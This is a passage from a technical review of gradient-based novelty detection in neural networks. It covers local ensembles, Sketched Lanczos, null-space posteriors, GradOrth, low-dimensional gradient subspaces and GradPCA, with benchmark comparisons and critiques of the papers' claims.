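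The Laplace variance also adds up squared components of the gradient, but it divides each one by the curvature in its direction. Without damping, the terms for nearly flat directions can become arbitrarily large, and the sum then depends mostly on the smallest eigenvalues, which are also the hardest to estimate. Madras and colleagues argue that a nearly singular Hessian is itself the sign of underdetermination, so a detector should use it rather than treat it as a numerical problem to repair, as practitioners usually do. They drop the terms for high-curvature directions and weight the rest equally. They make the same objection to methods that use influence functions to imitate resampling of the training data, because those methods also invert the Hessian.

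The objection is weaker against the damped variance. Damping caps the weight of each term and separates steep from flat directions much as m does, but gradually. The local-ensemble score also takes little compute at test time, because the detector finds the steep directions once and reuses them for every input. The SCOD detector of Sharma and colleagues has the same advantage.

### Comparisons with retrained networks

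Madras and colleagues first tested whether the local-ensemble score tracks the disagreement between networks that it is meant to approximate. On each of four tabular datasets, they trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seed. For each test input, they averaged the score over the 20 networks and compared it with the standard deviation of the 20 predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both Boston house prices and abalone, and 0.50 for a diabetes dataset, which they describe as much noisier. These figures probably overstate the score's accuracy a little, because a user normally has only one network to compute it from.

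They also fitted 20 small networks to noisy samples of the curve sin 4x, with x between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2, and tested them from −3 to 4. The networks disagreed most beyond the two ends of the training data and much less in the gap between the intervals, so novel inputs in the gap are harder to detect. In one network, removing just two directions gave an AUROC above 0.90, and removing ten worked best. Some estimated eigenvectors were quite inaccurate, but this did little harm to detection.

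The sine-curve test used a variant with loss gradients, which computes the score for several assumed labels and keeps the smallest.

In another test, Madras and colleagues added features to the tabular data that were, in training, weighted averages of two existing features. The training data therefore couldn't determine whether the network would rely on a new feature or on the two it came from. In the novel test inputs, each new feature still had an ordinary value but was no longer the weighted average of those two. Local ensembles detected these inputs better than three nearest-neighbour methods did, regardless of how many features were added.

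The results were much worse on photographs of celebrities. In one version of this test, the training set contained only men with eyeglasses and women without them, and the network had to classify sex. It misclassified 98% of the photographs that broke this pattern. The prediction-gradient score derived above detected them with an AUROC of 0.36, worse than chance, and reached between 0.52 and 0.58 in three similar versions. The loss-gradient variant reached 0.77 on the eyeglasses test, but the network's confidence alone gave 0.74, and the two scores stayed within about 0.03 of each other in all four versions. They are close because the loss gradient is the prediction gradient multiplied by the error, and the smallest error over the assumed labels shrinks as the network becomes confident.

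An error rate of 98% also means that the network followed the eyeglasses almost every time. If every training run finds that shortcut, the retrained networks will all make the same mistakes on these photographs, and even a full ensemble won't reveal them. The data permitted a different rule, but training might never have found one.

### How many directions to remove

The score overstates how much the prediction could vary if m is too small, because the residual still contains directions that the data constrain, and understates it if m is too large. In a deep network the eigenvalues fall off without an obvious boundary, so the choice of m is partly arbitrary.

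The paper's settings vary widely between experiments. The sine-curve networks had 22 weights, and the best setting removed almost half of the directions. In the test with added features, Madras and colleagues ran up to 2,000 steps on networks with roughly 2,500 weights. For the photographs, they removed 3,000 directions out of 1.37 million. In an experiment on choosing which images to label next, ten directions were enough to beat random selection, and using more didn't help.

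On the photographs, removing more directions improved detection in two of the four versions but not consistently in the others. Trying different values of m takes little extra computation, because anyone who has computed 3,000 eigenvectors can also score inputs with the first 500. But comparing the results requires examples of novel inputs, and a detector is supposed to work without them. Madras and colleagues suggest that the distribution of eigenvalues might indicate a good m, but leave this to future work. In practice, memory often limited how many eigenvectors they computed.

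### The Lanczos iteration and its memory cost

Madras and colleagues find the steep directions with the Lanczos iteration, a method from 1950 that needs only products of the matrix with a vector. For a Gauss-Newton matrix, one such product costs about twice as much as a gradient, and the computer never has to store the matrix. The algorithm starts from a random vector of length one and repeats three operations:

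1. multiply the latest vector by the matrix;
2. subtract its components along the previous two vectors;
3. rescale the result to length one.

Each multiplication stretches a vector most along the steepest directions. After k steps, the vectors span a space that contains good approximations to the leading eigenvectors. A residual depends only on this span, so the individual vectors don't need to be eigenvectors.

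In exact arithmetic, subtracting two components makes each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so the algorithm needs to keep only three vectors in working memory. In practice, rounding errors gradually tilt the vectors back towards eigenvectors that the algorithm has already found, and it finds them again. The standard remedy is to orthogonalize each new vector against all the earlier ones, which means storing all k of them, or kp numbers. For the 3,000 directions in the photograph experiment, that is about 4.1 billion numbers for a network of 1.37 million weights.

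Miani and colleagues found that the low-memory version can still recover the right space. They ran both versions for 40 steps on a network with 44,000 weights. The low-memory version returned several copies of some eigenvectors, but after they orthogonalized its output at the end, its leading ten-dimensional space almost coincided with that of the high-memory version. The difference between the projections onto the two spaces had a norm of 0.03, where 0 means the spaces are identical and 1 means one contains a direction orthogonal to the other. Orthogonalizing at the end doesn't save memory by itself, because it still needs all the vectors.

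### Why the sketch can come first

Sketched Lanczos, the method Miani and colleagues built on this finding, compresses each vector as soon as the iteration produces it, then discards the original. It compresses a vector by multiplying it by a random s × p matrix S, which flips the signs of the coordinates at random, applies a Fourier transform, and keeps s of the resulting coordinates, rescaled. If s is large enough, then with high probability S preserves all lengths in a given k-dimensional space to within a small relative error, and therefore approximately preserves inner products too.

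After k steps the computer holds the s × k matrix SV, where V is the p × k matrix of Lanczos vectors that it never stored in full. What the residual requires is an orthonormal basis U for the columns of V. The algorithm instead orthonormalizes the columns of SV. This gives

SV = U_S R,

where the columns of U_S are orthonormal and the small k × k matrix R records the subtractions and rescalings. Now imagine applying the same operations to the full vectors. The result would be VR⁻¹, which spans the same space as V and whose sketch is exactly U_S. Since the columns of U_S are orthonormal and S hardly changes lengths or inner products in this space, the columns of VR⁻¹ must be nearly orthonormal too. Orthogonalizing after sketching therefore has almost the same effect as orthogonalizing before it.

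The squared residual at a test input is then approximately

‖J(x)‖² − ‖U_Sᵀ S J(x)ᵀ‖².

Miani and colleagues compute the first term exactly and approximate only the second. They prove that the error is at most a small fraction of ‖J(x)‖², the squared length of the whole gradient. For a familiar input, most of the gradient should lie in the steep directions, so even an error within this bound can be large compared with the small residual that remains.

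The required s grows with the number of directions and outputs, but only logarithmically with the number of weights. At test time the method stores p + s(k + 1) numbers instead of kp. For a network with 3.86 million weights, 100 ordinary Lanczos vectors take 386 million numbers. With s = 10,000, the sketched vectors take about one million, and the matrix S adds roughly 3.9 million. The computing time doesn't fall, because every step still needs a pass over the training data.

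### Results at a fixed memory budget

Compression adds noise, but it also lets a detector remove more directions with the same memory. Miani and colleagues tested this tradeoff by giving each method enough memory for three vectors the length of the weight vector. Local ensembles and SCOD could remove three directions, while Sketched Lanczos computed between 30 and 132. A deep ensemble could contain three networks. Another baseline was diagonal Laplace, which keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix and so ignores all interactions between weights.

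| Training data and novel data | Weights | Sketched Lanczos | Local ensembles | SCOD | Diagonal Laplace | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) | 15,910 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Digits, Japanese characters | 15,910 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Clothing, digits | 44,426 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 272,378 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
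| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 272,378 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Faces, food | 3.86 million | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Faces, held-out kinds of face | 3.86 million | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Sketched Lanczos had or tied for the highest AUROC on every row except the two with digits as training data. It also led on seven of eight held-out classes for an ImageNet network with 197 million weights, although its AUROC there ranged from 0.37 to 0.83 and came from a single trained network. Miani and colleagues left out two ImageNet classes and 5 of 19 kinds of image corruption because no method reached an AUROC of 0.5 on them, so the averages they report for some larger groups of tests are somewhat too favourable to all the methods.

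The advantage seems to come from removing more directions, as intended. When the budget rose to ten vectors, local ensembles improved from 0.80 to 0.88 on clothing against digits and from 0.67 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Sketched Lanczos gained at most 0.01 on either comparison. The budget excludes the memory for the matrix S, and it includes only the three vectors SCOD keeps, not the 22 it needs while computing them.

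These experiments also support the decision to discard the eigenvalues. Miani and colleagues compared local ensembles with a low-rank Laplace approximation, which keeps the eigenvalues. With three directions, the two methods had the same AUROC to two decimals in every row of the table. It also made little difference whether the directions came from the Hessian or the Gauss-Newton matrix.

The result for house numbers is harder to reconcile with the underdetermination view. The ensemble of retrained networks did worse than chance, and ten networks did no better than three, with an AUROC of 0.45. Local ensembles are meant to approximate retrained networks with less computation, so the real ensemble should have done at least as well as they did. The retrained networks disagreed less about house numbers than about familiar photographs, but the gradient residual was usually larger for the house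 numbers, so here it detects something other than the disagreement it was meant to approximate.

### The failure on handwritten digits

When the network was trained on digits, the low-rank scores did worse than chance, usually ranking digits as more novel than clothing. Miani and colleagues report this result without explaining it. Removing more directions hardly helped. With the larger budget, local ensembles removed ten directions and Sketched Lanczos computed 150, and their AUROCs against clothing were 0.27 and 0.28. But 150 is still less than 1% of the number of weights in the network, and 60,000 training digits with ten outputs each could constrain most of those weights.

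The success of the other two methods suggests a possible explanation. Pixels near the corners of the image are black in every training digit. In a fully connected network like this one, the gradient for a weight attached to a pixel is proportional to the pixel's brightness, so training never changes the weights attached to those pixels, and they keep their random starting values. Clothing and Japanese characters fill more of the frame, and networks with different starting values disagree on images where these pixels are bright. Diagonal Laplace gives these weights the full variance of the prior and shrinks the variance of most others, so these weights strongly affect its score. Local ensembles include the same weights but give equal importance to nearly 16,000 other directions, which can mask their effect.

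If this explanation is right, predictions on clothing are underdetermined, and the low-rank scores fail because they remove too few of the directions that the digits constrain. But this doesn't explain why the AUROC falls below 0.5, which means that the part of the gradient outside the removed directions is usually shorter for clothing than for digits. The network's hidden units may be responsible. They use the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs, and pictures of clothing have more bright pixels, which can make those inputs large. The experiments don't test either explanation.

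### A posterior on the null space

Sketched Lanczos can score an input, but it can't produce alternative networks, because it stores only compressed directions. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, developed a way to draw such networks without storing any directions. They define a Gaussian over the weights,

N(θ*, (I − P)/a),

where P is the projection onto the span of all the training gradients and a is the prior precision. It has the prior's full variance in the null space of the Gauss-Newton matrix, the directions without any curvature, and no variance in the others. Its variance for an output is the squared residual divided by a, so the local-ensemble score returns as a Bayesian variance. It is the posterior of the linearised network if the network fits its labels perfectly and the labels contain no noise.

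Miani and colleagues wanted to prevent underfitting, the loss of accuracy that often follows when a Bayesian method averages over many weight settings. Draws from their posterior leave the linearised predictions on all training examples unchanged. In their tests, averaging over the draws preserved the original network's accuracy on four image datasets. Diagonal Laplace lowered it from 89.7% to 85.5% on pictures of clothing.

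Drawing a sample means taking a random vector and removing its component in the span of the training gradients. For n examples and t outputs, doing this directly requires inverting an nt × nt matrix. Miani and colleagues avoid this by splitting the training data into small batches. A weight change lies in the overall null space exactly when it lies in the null space of every batch. John von Neumann proved that projecting onto two such spaces in turn, over and over, converges to the projection onto their intersection, and Israel Halperin extended the result to any finite number of spaces in 1962. For a batch with stacked Jacobian M, one projection replaces the vector v by

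v − Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹Mv,

and the matrix to invert has only as many rows as the batch has outputs. After enough rounds, adding v to the trained weights gives one draw. A round takes about as long as an epoch of training, and no step has to store a set of long eigenvectors.

Fitting a line θ₁x + θ₂ to training points at x = 1/3 and x = 2 shows how the method converges. Two points determine a line, so the null space contains only zero. The two gradients, (1/3, 1) and (2, 1), are at an angle of 45 degrees, and each round after the first halves the remaining vector. After ten rounds, little more than a thousandth of the original vector is left. If the points were much closer together, the gradients would be almost parallel and the vector would shrink much more slowly. Large datasets contain many similar examples, so the number of rounds can affect the result.

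The theory gives less support for novelty detection than Miani and colleagues suggest. They prove that the variance is zero on the training data and positive for any input whose gradient lies partly outside the span of the training gradients. But new photographs from the familiar distribution usually have such gradients too. A detector has to separate them from novel inputs, and Miani and colleagues don't prove that novel inputs have more variance. The null space can also have very few dimensions. The 60,000 MNIST digits supply 600,000 output gradients, many more than the number of weights in a small convolutional network. In that case the score may depend mainly on how early the algorithm stops.

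For networks with many outputs, Miani and colleagues replace each example's Jacobian with its loss gradient, which leaves one row per example. The draws then preserve the loss on each training example to first order, but not the predictions. This substitution makes the method feasible for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.4% to 85.5%.

The detection score was the largest variance among the logits. When the network was trained on clothing and tested on digits, the null-space posterior reached an AUROC of 0.861, the loss-gradient version 0.914, and the network's highest class probability 0.714. When the novel inputs were Japanese characters instead, the null-space posterior reached 0.867 and the highest class probability 0.664. For networks trained on the other three datasets, the null-space posterior improved on the highest class probability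 by at most 0.02. With digits as training data and clothing as novel inputs, for example, the two scored 0.926 and 0.924. The experiment used a convolutional network, so it doesn't show whether the full null space would have prevented the failure in the fully connected one.

A comparison on face images better shows how much the choice between these methods matters. Miani and colleagues gave each method enough memory for 300 copies of the weights, a hundred times the smaller budget in the Sketched Lanczos experiments. With eyeglasses as the held-out feature, the null-space posterior scored 0.75, Sketched Lanczos and low-rank Laplace 0.74, and local ensembles and SCOD 0.73. The five methods also scored within 0.03 of each other on three other kinds of novel image. With this much memory, it made little difference how a method found the steep directions or whether it kept their eigenvalues.

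## The representation view: familiar gradients fill a small subspace

A detector can also treat the gradient as a description of the input, without estimating what other plausible networks would predict. In the representation view, the gradients of familiar inputs lie close to a small subspace, and an input is novel if its gradient points outside that subspace. This view needs neither a posterior nor an ensemble, so it is consistent with the gradient residual detecting the house numbers better than retrained networks did.

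The drawback is that a novel input's gradient is not guaranteed to leave the subspace. Whether it does has to be measured, and most of the support for this view comes from such measurements.

### Why a linear layer's gradients lie in the span of its inputs

Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector h by a weight matrix W. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

g hᵀ,

where g is now the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of h. Summing over a batch gives Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ, whose rows are linear combinations of the vectors hᵢ. Gradient descent can therefore change the rows of W only along directions that the layer's training inputs span. The weights attached to pixels that are black in every training digit are a special case, since they never move at all.

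The same holds in deeper networks and with other losses, which change g but not the form of the product. In a convolutional layer, small patches of the layer's input replace h.

### GradOrth decomposes activations and projects a gradient

Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, built a detector on this fact. It uses only the network's final layer. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the input to that layer is a vector of 2,048 features. The method has four steps:

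1. run a small random sample of training images through the network, ten per class for ImageNet, and collect their feature vectors as the columns of a matrix;
2. compute the singular value decomposition of this matrix and keep enough leading left singular vectors, S, to account for 97% of its squared entries;
3. compute the final layer's loss gradient at the test image and multiply it by SSᵀ;
4. use the length of the result as the score, where a small value means the image is novel.

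The decomposed matrix thus holds activations, and a gradient appears only at test time. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) object that nothing justifies using the main directions of the activations as the main directions of the gradients. The span argument doesn't answer this objection, because it shows only where gradients can lie, not where most of them do. The step would be justified if the errors g were independent of the features h, because the average outer product of the gradients would then factor into one matrix for the errors and one for the features. Kronecker-factored curvature relies on the same assumption, which holds only approximately in a trained classifier because the errors depend on the features.

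The score itself is simpler than its description suggests. The projected gradient is g(SSᵀh)ᵀ, and its length is

‖g‖ · ‖Sᵀh‖.

The factor ‖g‖ measures the error under an assumed label, and the other factor measures how much of the feature vector lies in the familiar subspace. Behpour and colleagues don't specify the label for test images. When Seleznova and colleagues reimplemented the method, they used a uniform label, which gives every class the same probability. With that label, ‖g‖ is zero when the network's prediction is also uniform and close to one when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so GradOrth multiplies a measure of confidence by the length of the feature vector's projection onto the familiar subspace. If the label were the predicted class instead, ‖g‖ would be close to zero for confidently classified images, and the detector would flag the most familiar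 images as novel.

The projection improves detection beyond what the length of the gradient achieves alone. Without the decomposition, the average FPR95 on ImageNet rose from about 19% to 32.7%. That variant projects onto the span of all the sampled feature vectors, and 10,000 vectors will usually span all 2,048 dimensions, so the projection removes almost nothing. The number of sampled images hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 5 to 40 per class lowered the FPR95 by less than half a percentage point.

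### How small the familiar subspace is

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, decompose the gradients themselves, across all layers of the network. They avoid assuming a label by differentiating the energy, −log Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x), where fⱼ is the logit for class j. Its gradient is

−Σⱼ pⱼ(x) ∇fⱼ(x),

the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities and with its sign reversed. This gradient doesn't vanish when the network becomes confident. Wu and colleagues subtract the training mean, rescale each coordinate by its variance and find the top principal components with a power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a set of vectors by the gradient covariance. They also tried a cheaper subspace, spanned by the average gradient of each class.

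They then measured how much of a gradient lies outside each subspace, using a network with 11.2 million weights trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are the residual's length as a share of the whole gradient's length.

| Subspace | Training images | Familiar test images | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten class averages | 0.66 | 0.68 | not reported |
| Ten principal components | 0.60 | 0.62 | not reported |
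| 200 principal components | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.87 |

The last row is the most direct evidence for the representation view, and it eases the worry about null-space methods and new familiar inputs. In that row, 200 directions contain over 99% of the squared length of a familiar test image's gradient, almost exactly as much as for training images, but only about a quarter for house numbers. However, the comparison covers one network and one novel dataset, and house numbers look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

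The first two rows are less encouraging for methods that use one direction per class. Ten class averages miss about 46% of a familiar gradient's squared length. Wu and colleagues also found that novel gradients have ordinary values along roughly the first t components, where t is the number of classes, and unusually large values along later ones. When they scored images by distance to nearby training gradients, the FPR95 was 39% with class averages, 36% with ten principal components and 22% with 200.

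Wu and colleagues pass the gradient's position within the subspace to existing detectors, some of which need a small linear classifier trained on the reduced gradients. They say they don't use the residual as their score because of the computation it requires. Once the projection exists, though, the residual takes little extra computation, because its squared length is the gradient's squared length minus the projection's, as in Sketched Lanczos. Leaving it out also discards the quantity that separated house numbers from familiar images so well.

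### The ImageNet results of 2023

Both papers tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the same four sources of novel images: photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and close-ups of textures. The table gives the FPR95 in percent. ReAct clips unusually large activations, and ASH-B removes most of the activations in a late layer. GradNorm uses the length of a gradient without projecting it.

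| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradOrth | 11.0 | 19.6 | 33.7 | 11.2 | 18.9 |
| ASH-B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 33.5 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| GradNorm | 42.5 | 40.7 | 43.5 | 34.5 | 40.3 |
| ReAct on reduced gradients | 19.9 | 45.3 | 0.0 | 26.9 | 23.0 |
| ReAct on features | 19.5 | 24.1 | 33.5 | 45.7 | 30.7 |

The GradOrth average here is the mean of the four columns, but the paper prints 18.6%. Either figure is better than the best baseline in its comparison. On MobileNet, a smaller network, GradOrth averaged 27.7%, compared with 31.6% for the best baseline.

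The abstract of Wu and colleagues' paper reports an 11-point improvement, but that is for an ensemble of gradients and features. Gradients alone gained 7.7 points, all of which comes from a perfect score on Places. On the other three sources, the average FPR95 is 30.7% with gradients and 29.8% with features. SUN and Places contain similar kinds of scenes, yet the same detector missed 45% of the SUN images. The other three networks in the paper had an FPR95 between 37% and 57% on Places with ReAct. The perfect score seems more likely to come from an artefact, perhaps in how the images were prepared for this network, than from a real difference between the two scene collections.

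Results on the other networks are more representative of the method. Reduced gradients improved on the best feature-based score by 5 to 7 points on MobileNet, DenseNet and a vision transformer. The gain was smaller when CIFAR-100 images were the novel inputs for a CIFAR-10 network. Reduced gradients reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.905 for a nearest-neighbour score on ordinary features. Sketched Lanczos and its competitors had done little better than chance on the same pair of datasets. Since a feature-based score also did well here, the larger network probably explains much of that difference.

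### Training sorts the gradients by class

Wu and colleagues found the subspace by brute force, whereas GradPCA starts from a theory of why it exists. Let M be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of n training inputs, for a network with a single output. Principal component analysis uses the leading eigenvectors of MMᵀ, which is p × p, where p is the length of each gradient. The neural tangent kernel, the table of inner products between gradients, is MᵀM and is only n × n. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If v is a unit eigenvector of the kernel with nonzero eigenvalue σ, then Mv/√σ is the matching eigenvector of MMᵀ.

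For squared error, MMᵀ is n times the Gauss-Newton matrix, so its leading eigenvectors are the same steep directions that a local ensemble holds fixed. The two views can therefore lead to the same subspace for different reasons.

Even the smaller matrix, the kernel, has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images, but training gives it a simple structure. In a well-trained classifier, inputs of the same class have similar gradients, while inputs of different classes have nearly orthogonal ones, so a weight update on one picture of a cat changes the output mainly for other cats. If we sort the inputs by class, the kernel has large entries in square blocks along its diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Researchers call the development of this structure during training neural tangent kernel alignment, and Seleznova and colleagues cite earlier work that links it to good generalization.

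Suppose there are t classes with m inputs each, and let A be the matrix whose columns are the class-mean gradients. Then

MᵀM = (AᵀA) ⊗ 1ₘ1ₘᵀ + ξ.

The first term repeats each entry of the t × t table of inner products between class means in an m × m block, so its rank is at most t. The remainder ξ is zero if every input's gradient equals the mean gradient of its class. When ξ is small, a detector can replace 50,000 gradients with ten class means and lose little.

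### The GradPCA score

GradPCA carries out principal component analysis on those means. Before deployment, it

1. averages the gradients within each class and subtracts the overall mean ḡ from each average;
2. computes the eigenvectors of the t × t table of inner products between the centred means;
3. keeps enough of them to retain 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and converts them into directions in weight space.

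Let P be the projection onto these directions. The score of a new input is

s(x) = ‖P(J(x)ᵀ − ḡ)‖ / ‖J(x)ᵀ − ḡ‖,

the cosine of the angle between the centred gradient and the subspace. It lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the input is novel. The square of the score is one minus the squared residual's share of the squared length, so GradPCA differs from a residual score mainly in dividing by the length of the gradient. With balanced classes the centred means add up to zero, which leaves at most t − 1 directions, or nine for CIFAR-10.

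GradPCA needs a single output from a classifier with t logits. The paper defines this output as the largest logit, but describes its default implementation as averaging or summing the logits. This choice matters because the default also differentiates only the weights of the final classifier layer. Each logit is the product of one row of the weight matrix W with the features h, plus a bias, so the derivative of the average logit with respect to every row is h/t. The gradient is therefore t scaled copies of the feature vector, and the bias terms cancel when the mean is subtracted. Applying the same procedure directly to the features would give exactly the same score without computing any gradient.

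If we differentiate the largest logit, only the predicted class's row has a nonzero gradient, which is again h. Apart from a constant for the bias, the inner product of two gradients is the inner product of their features if the predicted classes match, and zero otherwise. The kernel for this layer therefore has diagonal blocks in any accurate classifier, whether or not the gradients in the rest of the network are aligned.

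The gradients of the default version contain no information beyond the features and, at most, the predicted class. GradOrth has the same limitation, since its score depends only on the final features and the predicted probabilities. This weakens one of the paper's arguments for gradients. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that a novel input is less likely to match familiar inputs in gradient space than in feature space, because gradient space has many more dimensions. That may still be true of gradients from many layers.

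### A guarantee in one direction

Seleznova and colleagues prove that every detector does no better than chance on at least one distribution of novel inputs. They therefore define novelty without reference to a particular set of novel inputs, calling an input novel if it lies outside the support of the familiar distribution, roughly the region where familiar inputs can occur.

Their main theorem covers any feature map φ, including gradients. Let C be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the familiar distribution, and let P now project onto the range of C. If φ is continuous at x and Pφ(x) is shorter than φ(x), then x is novel.

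To see why, let v be the part of φ(x) that the projection removes. Since Cv = 0, the average of (vᵀφ)² over familiar inputs is zero, so vᵀφ is zero for almost all of them. But vᵀφ(x) = ‖v‖² > 0, and by continuity vᵀφ stays positive in a neighbourhood of x. A familiar input therefore has probability zero of falling in that neighbourhood, so x is outside the support.

The idealized detector is guaranteed never to flag a familiar input, but it can miss any number of novel ones. It flags nothing if familiar gradients span the whole space.

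A real detector has only an estimate of C. A second theorem assumes that the true C has rank exactly t, that its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is λ, and that the estimate differs from it by at most ε in spectral norm, with ε smaller than λ. The input is then certain to be novel if the squared share of φ(x) in the estimated subspace is below

1 − 2ε/(λ − ε).

If ε is λ/21, this threshold is 0.9. Once ε reaches λ/3, the threshold is zero or less and the theorem can't certify any input.

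The assumption about rank is the hardest to satisfy. It requires familiar gradients to have no variation outside t directions, but Wu and colleagues found that ten class averages failed to capture almost half of a familiar gradient's squared length. They used a different network and gradients from all its layers, so their result doesn't give the error for GradPCA's default. In practice, users set the threshold from familiar data, commonly so that 5% of familiar inputs raise a false alarm. The theorem explains why a small projection is a reasonable sign of novelty, but it doesn't guarantee that the decisions of a detector calibrated this way are correct.

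### Six benchmarks

Seleznova and colleagues tested GradPCA on two public networks for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One network in each pair was trained first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger and more varied collection, and then on the dataset itself, while the other was trained only on the dataset. They kept each method's settings the same throughout, except for a kernel width that they chose based on its results on ImageNet. The novel images came from six sources for the CIFAR networks and four for the ImageNet networks.

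The table gives average AUROCs for five of the six benchmarks. Nearest neighbours measures distance in feature space to individual training images, and Mahalanobis measures it to class means. Energy measures confidence from the logits. GAIA-Z looks for abnormal patterns in gradients with respect to the input and needs no training data.

| Network | GradPCA | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Energy | GAIA-Z |
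|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.780 | 0.735 |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 0.940 | 0.922 | 0.907 | 0.855 | 0.640 |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 0.821 | 0.730 | 0.747 | 0.676 | 0.687 |
| ImageNet, from scratch | 0.902 | 0.613 | 0.436 | 0.839 | 0.727 |

On the sixth benchmark, a CIFAR-100 network trained from scratch, GAIA-Z reached 0.886, energy 0.843, nearest neighbours 0.839 and Mahalanobis 0.837.

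GradPCA's main strength is consistency. It had the highest average AUROC over the six benchmarks, and its lowest score in the table is 0.821, while each of the other four methods fell below 0.75 at least once. However, the paper overstates the default version's results when it says GradPCA ranked in the top three almost everywhere. By average AUROC, the default came fourth on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network and sixth on the one trained from scratch. It ranked first by AUROC on the pretrained ImageNet network, but its FPR95 there was 66%, worse than the 62% for Mahalanobis and 56% for kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of principal component analysis on the features.

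Some of the other methods' failures may be due to their fixed settings. ReAct, for example, scored 0.21 on one benchmark with a default threshold that users would normally adjust.

The older gradient methods did not match their 2023 results. GradOrth scored 0.903 on the ImageNet network trained from scratch, marginally above GradPCA, but only 0.661 on the pretrained one, with an FPR95 of 96%. The method of Wu and colleagues scored 0.780 and 0.736 on the same two networks. These tests used different networks from the original papers and a newer set of familiar test images, ImageNetV2. They also used a reimplementation of GradOrth, whose creators had released no code, and only one of the detectors that Wu and colleagues had combined with their gradients. The drops are therefore weak evidence against either paper's original figures, but they suggest that the rankings depend heavily on the network.

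### Pretrained features change which methods work

In the paired networks, pretraining appears to be one source of this dependence. Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis scored higher on the pretrained network for all three datasets, by margins of 0.05 to 0.31. GAIA-Z scored higher on the network trained from scratch for all three. Energy scored clearly higher without pretraining on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but slightly higher with it on CIFAR-100.

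Seleznova and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each kind of method relies on. Distance and subspace methods need familiar inputs to form a regular shape in feature space, and broad pretraining provides features that describe many kinds of image well. Confidence-based methods need the network to behave oddly on novel inputs, but a network with general features behaves more normally on them, which removes the signal.

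GradPCA only partly fits this account. On CIFAR-10, it scored higher with pretraining than without. On ImageNet, its score was lower with pretraining, although its rank among the detectors rose from third to first. The paper says the pretrained ImageNet network was harder for every detector, but its results contradict this, since nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis both scored higher on that network.

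The pretrained networks also differ from the others in architecture. On CIFAR, the pretrained network has 50 layers, while the other has 34 and an older design. On ImageNet, the pretrained network has twice as many layers as the other. With only one pair per dataset, the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of pretraining. Pretraining also makes it less clear which images are novel. ImageNet-21k includes many plants, animals and scenes, so some test images may belong to none of the classifier's classes but still resemble pictures used in pretraining.

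### Costs and the choice of layers

GradPCA's preparation takes about as long as one epoch of training. On a single workstation graphics card, it took 2 minutes for CIFAR-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 90 for ImageNet. Storing the directions takes at most 78 megabytes for CIFAR-100 and 7.5 gigabytes for ImageNet, which has more classes and uses a network with a larger final layer. The default setting usually keeps fewer than half of the directions, so it needs less storage than this. The method requires class labels for the training data, and its theory applies only to classification.

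At test time, GradPCA processed about 2,650 images per second on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network, nearly as many as a score based on the highest class probability. On ImageNet, it processed 103 to 128 images per second, about a quarter as many as that score did.

Differentiating the whole network is much slower. Wu and colleagues needed 0.75 seconds per image for a ResNet-50, almost all of it for the backward pass, though they used older hardware and timed single images. On CIFAR-10, they needed 14 hours to compute 200 principal components but only about 20 seconds to compute the ten class averages.

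The extra computation doesn't always help. GradOrth did slightly worse on ImageNet, with an FPR95 of 20.4%, when Behpour and colleagues averaged its score over all layers. But GradPCA's FPR95 on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network improved from 20% to 10% when Seleznova and colleagues used the weights of a whole block of layers instead of the classifier layer. They report that the best choice of layers varies by model, as it did for SCOD.

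On the same network, a version that finds its directions from a batch of individual gradients instead of class means lowered the FPR95 to 3%, compared with 5% for nearest neighbours and 8% for Mahalanobis. This result and the gain Wu and colleagues saw from 200 components suggest that class means discard directions that are useful for detection. But Seleznova and colleagues recommend the batch version, which needs the kernel of the individual gradients, only for datasets with few classes.

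## The statistical-test view: Fisher-weighted scores in generative models

Most of the detectors above work on networks that predict something about an input, such as its class. A generative model instead learns the distribution of the inputs. It assigns a probability density p(x | θ) to every image x, and training adjusts the weights θ to raise the density of the training images. This density, called the likelihood of x, often fails as a novelty score, even though unfamiliar images should have low likelihood. To address this, several groups turned to the gradient of the log-likelihood and to the score test, a statistical test introduced in 1948.

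### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihoods

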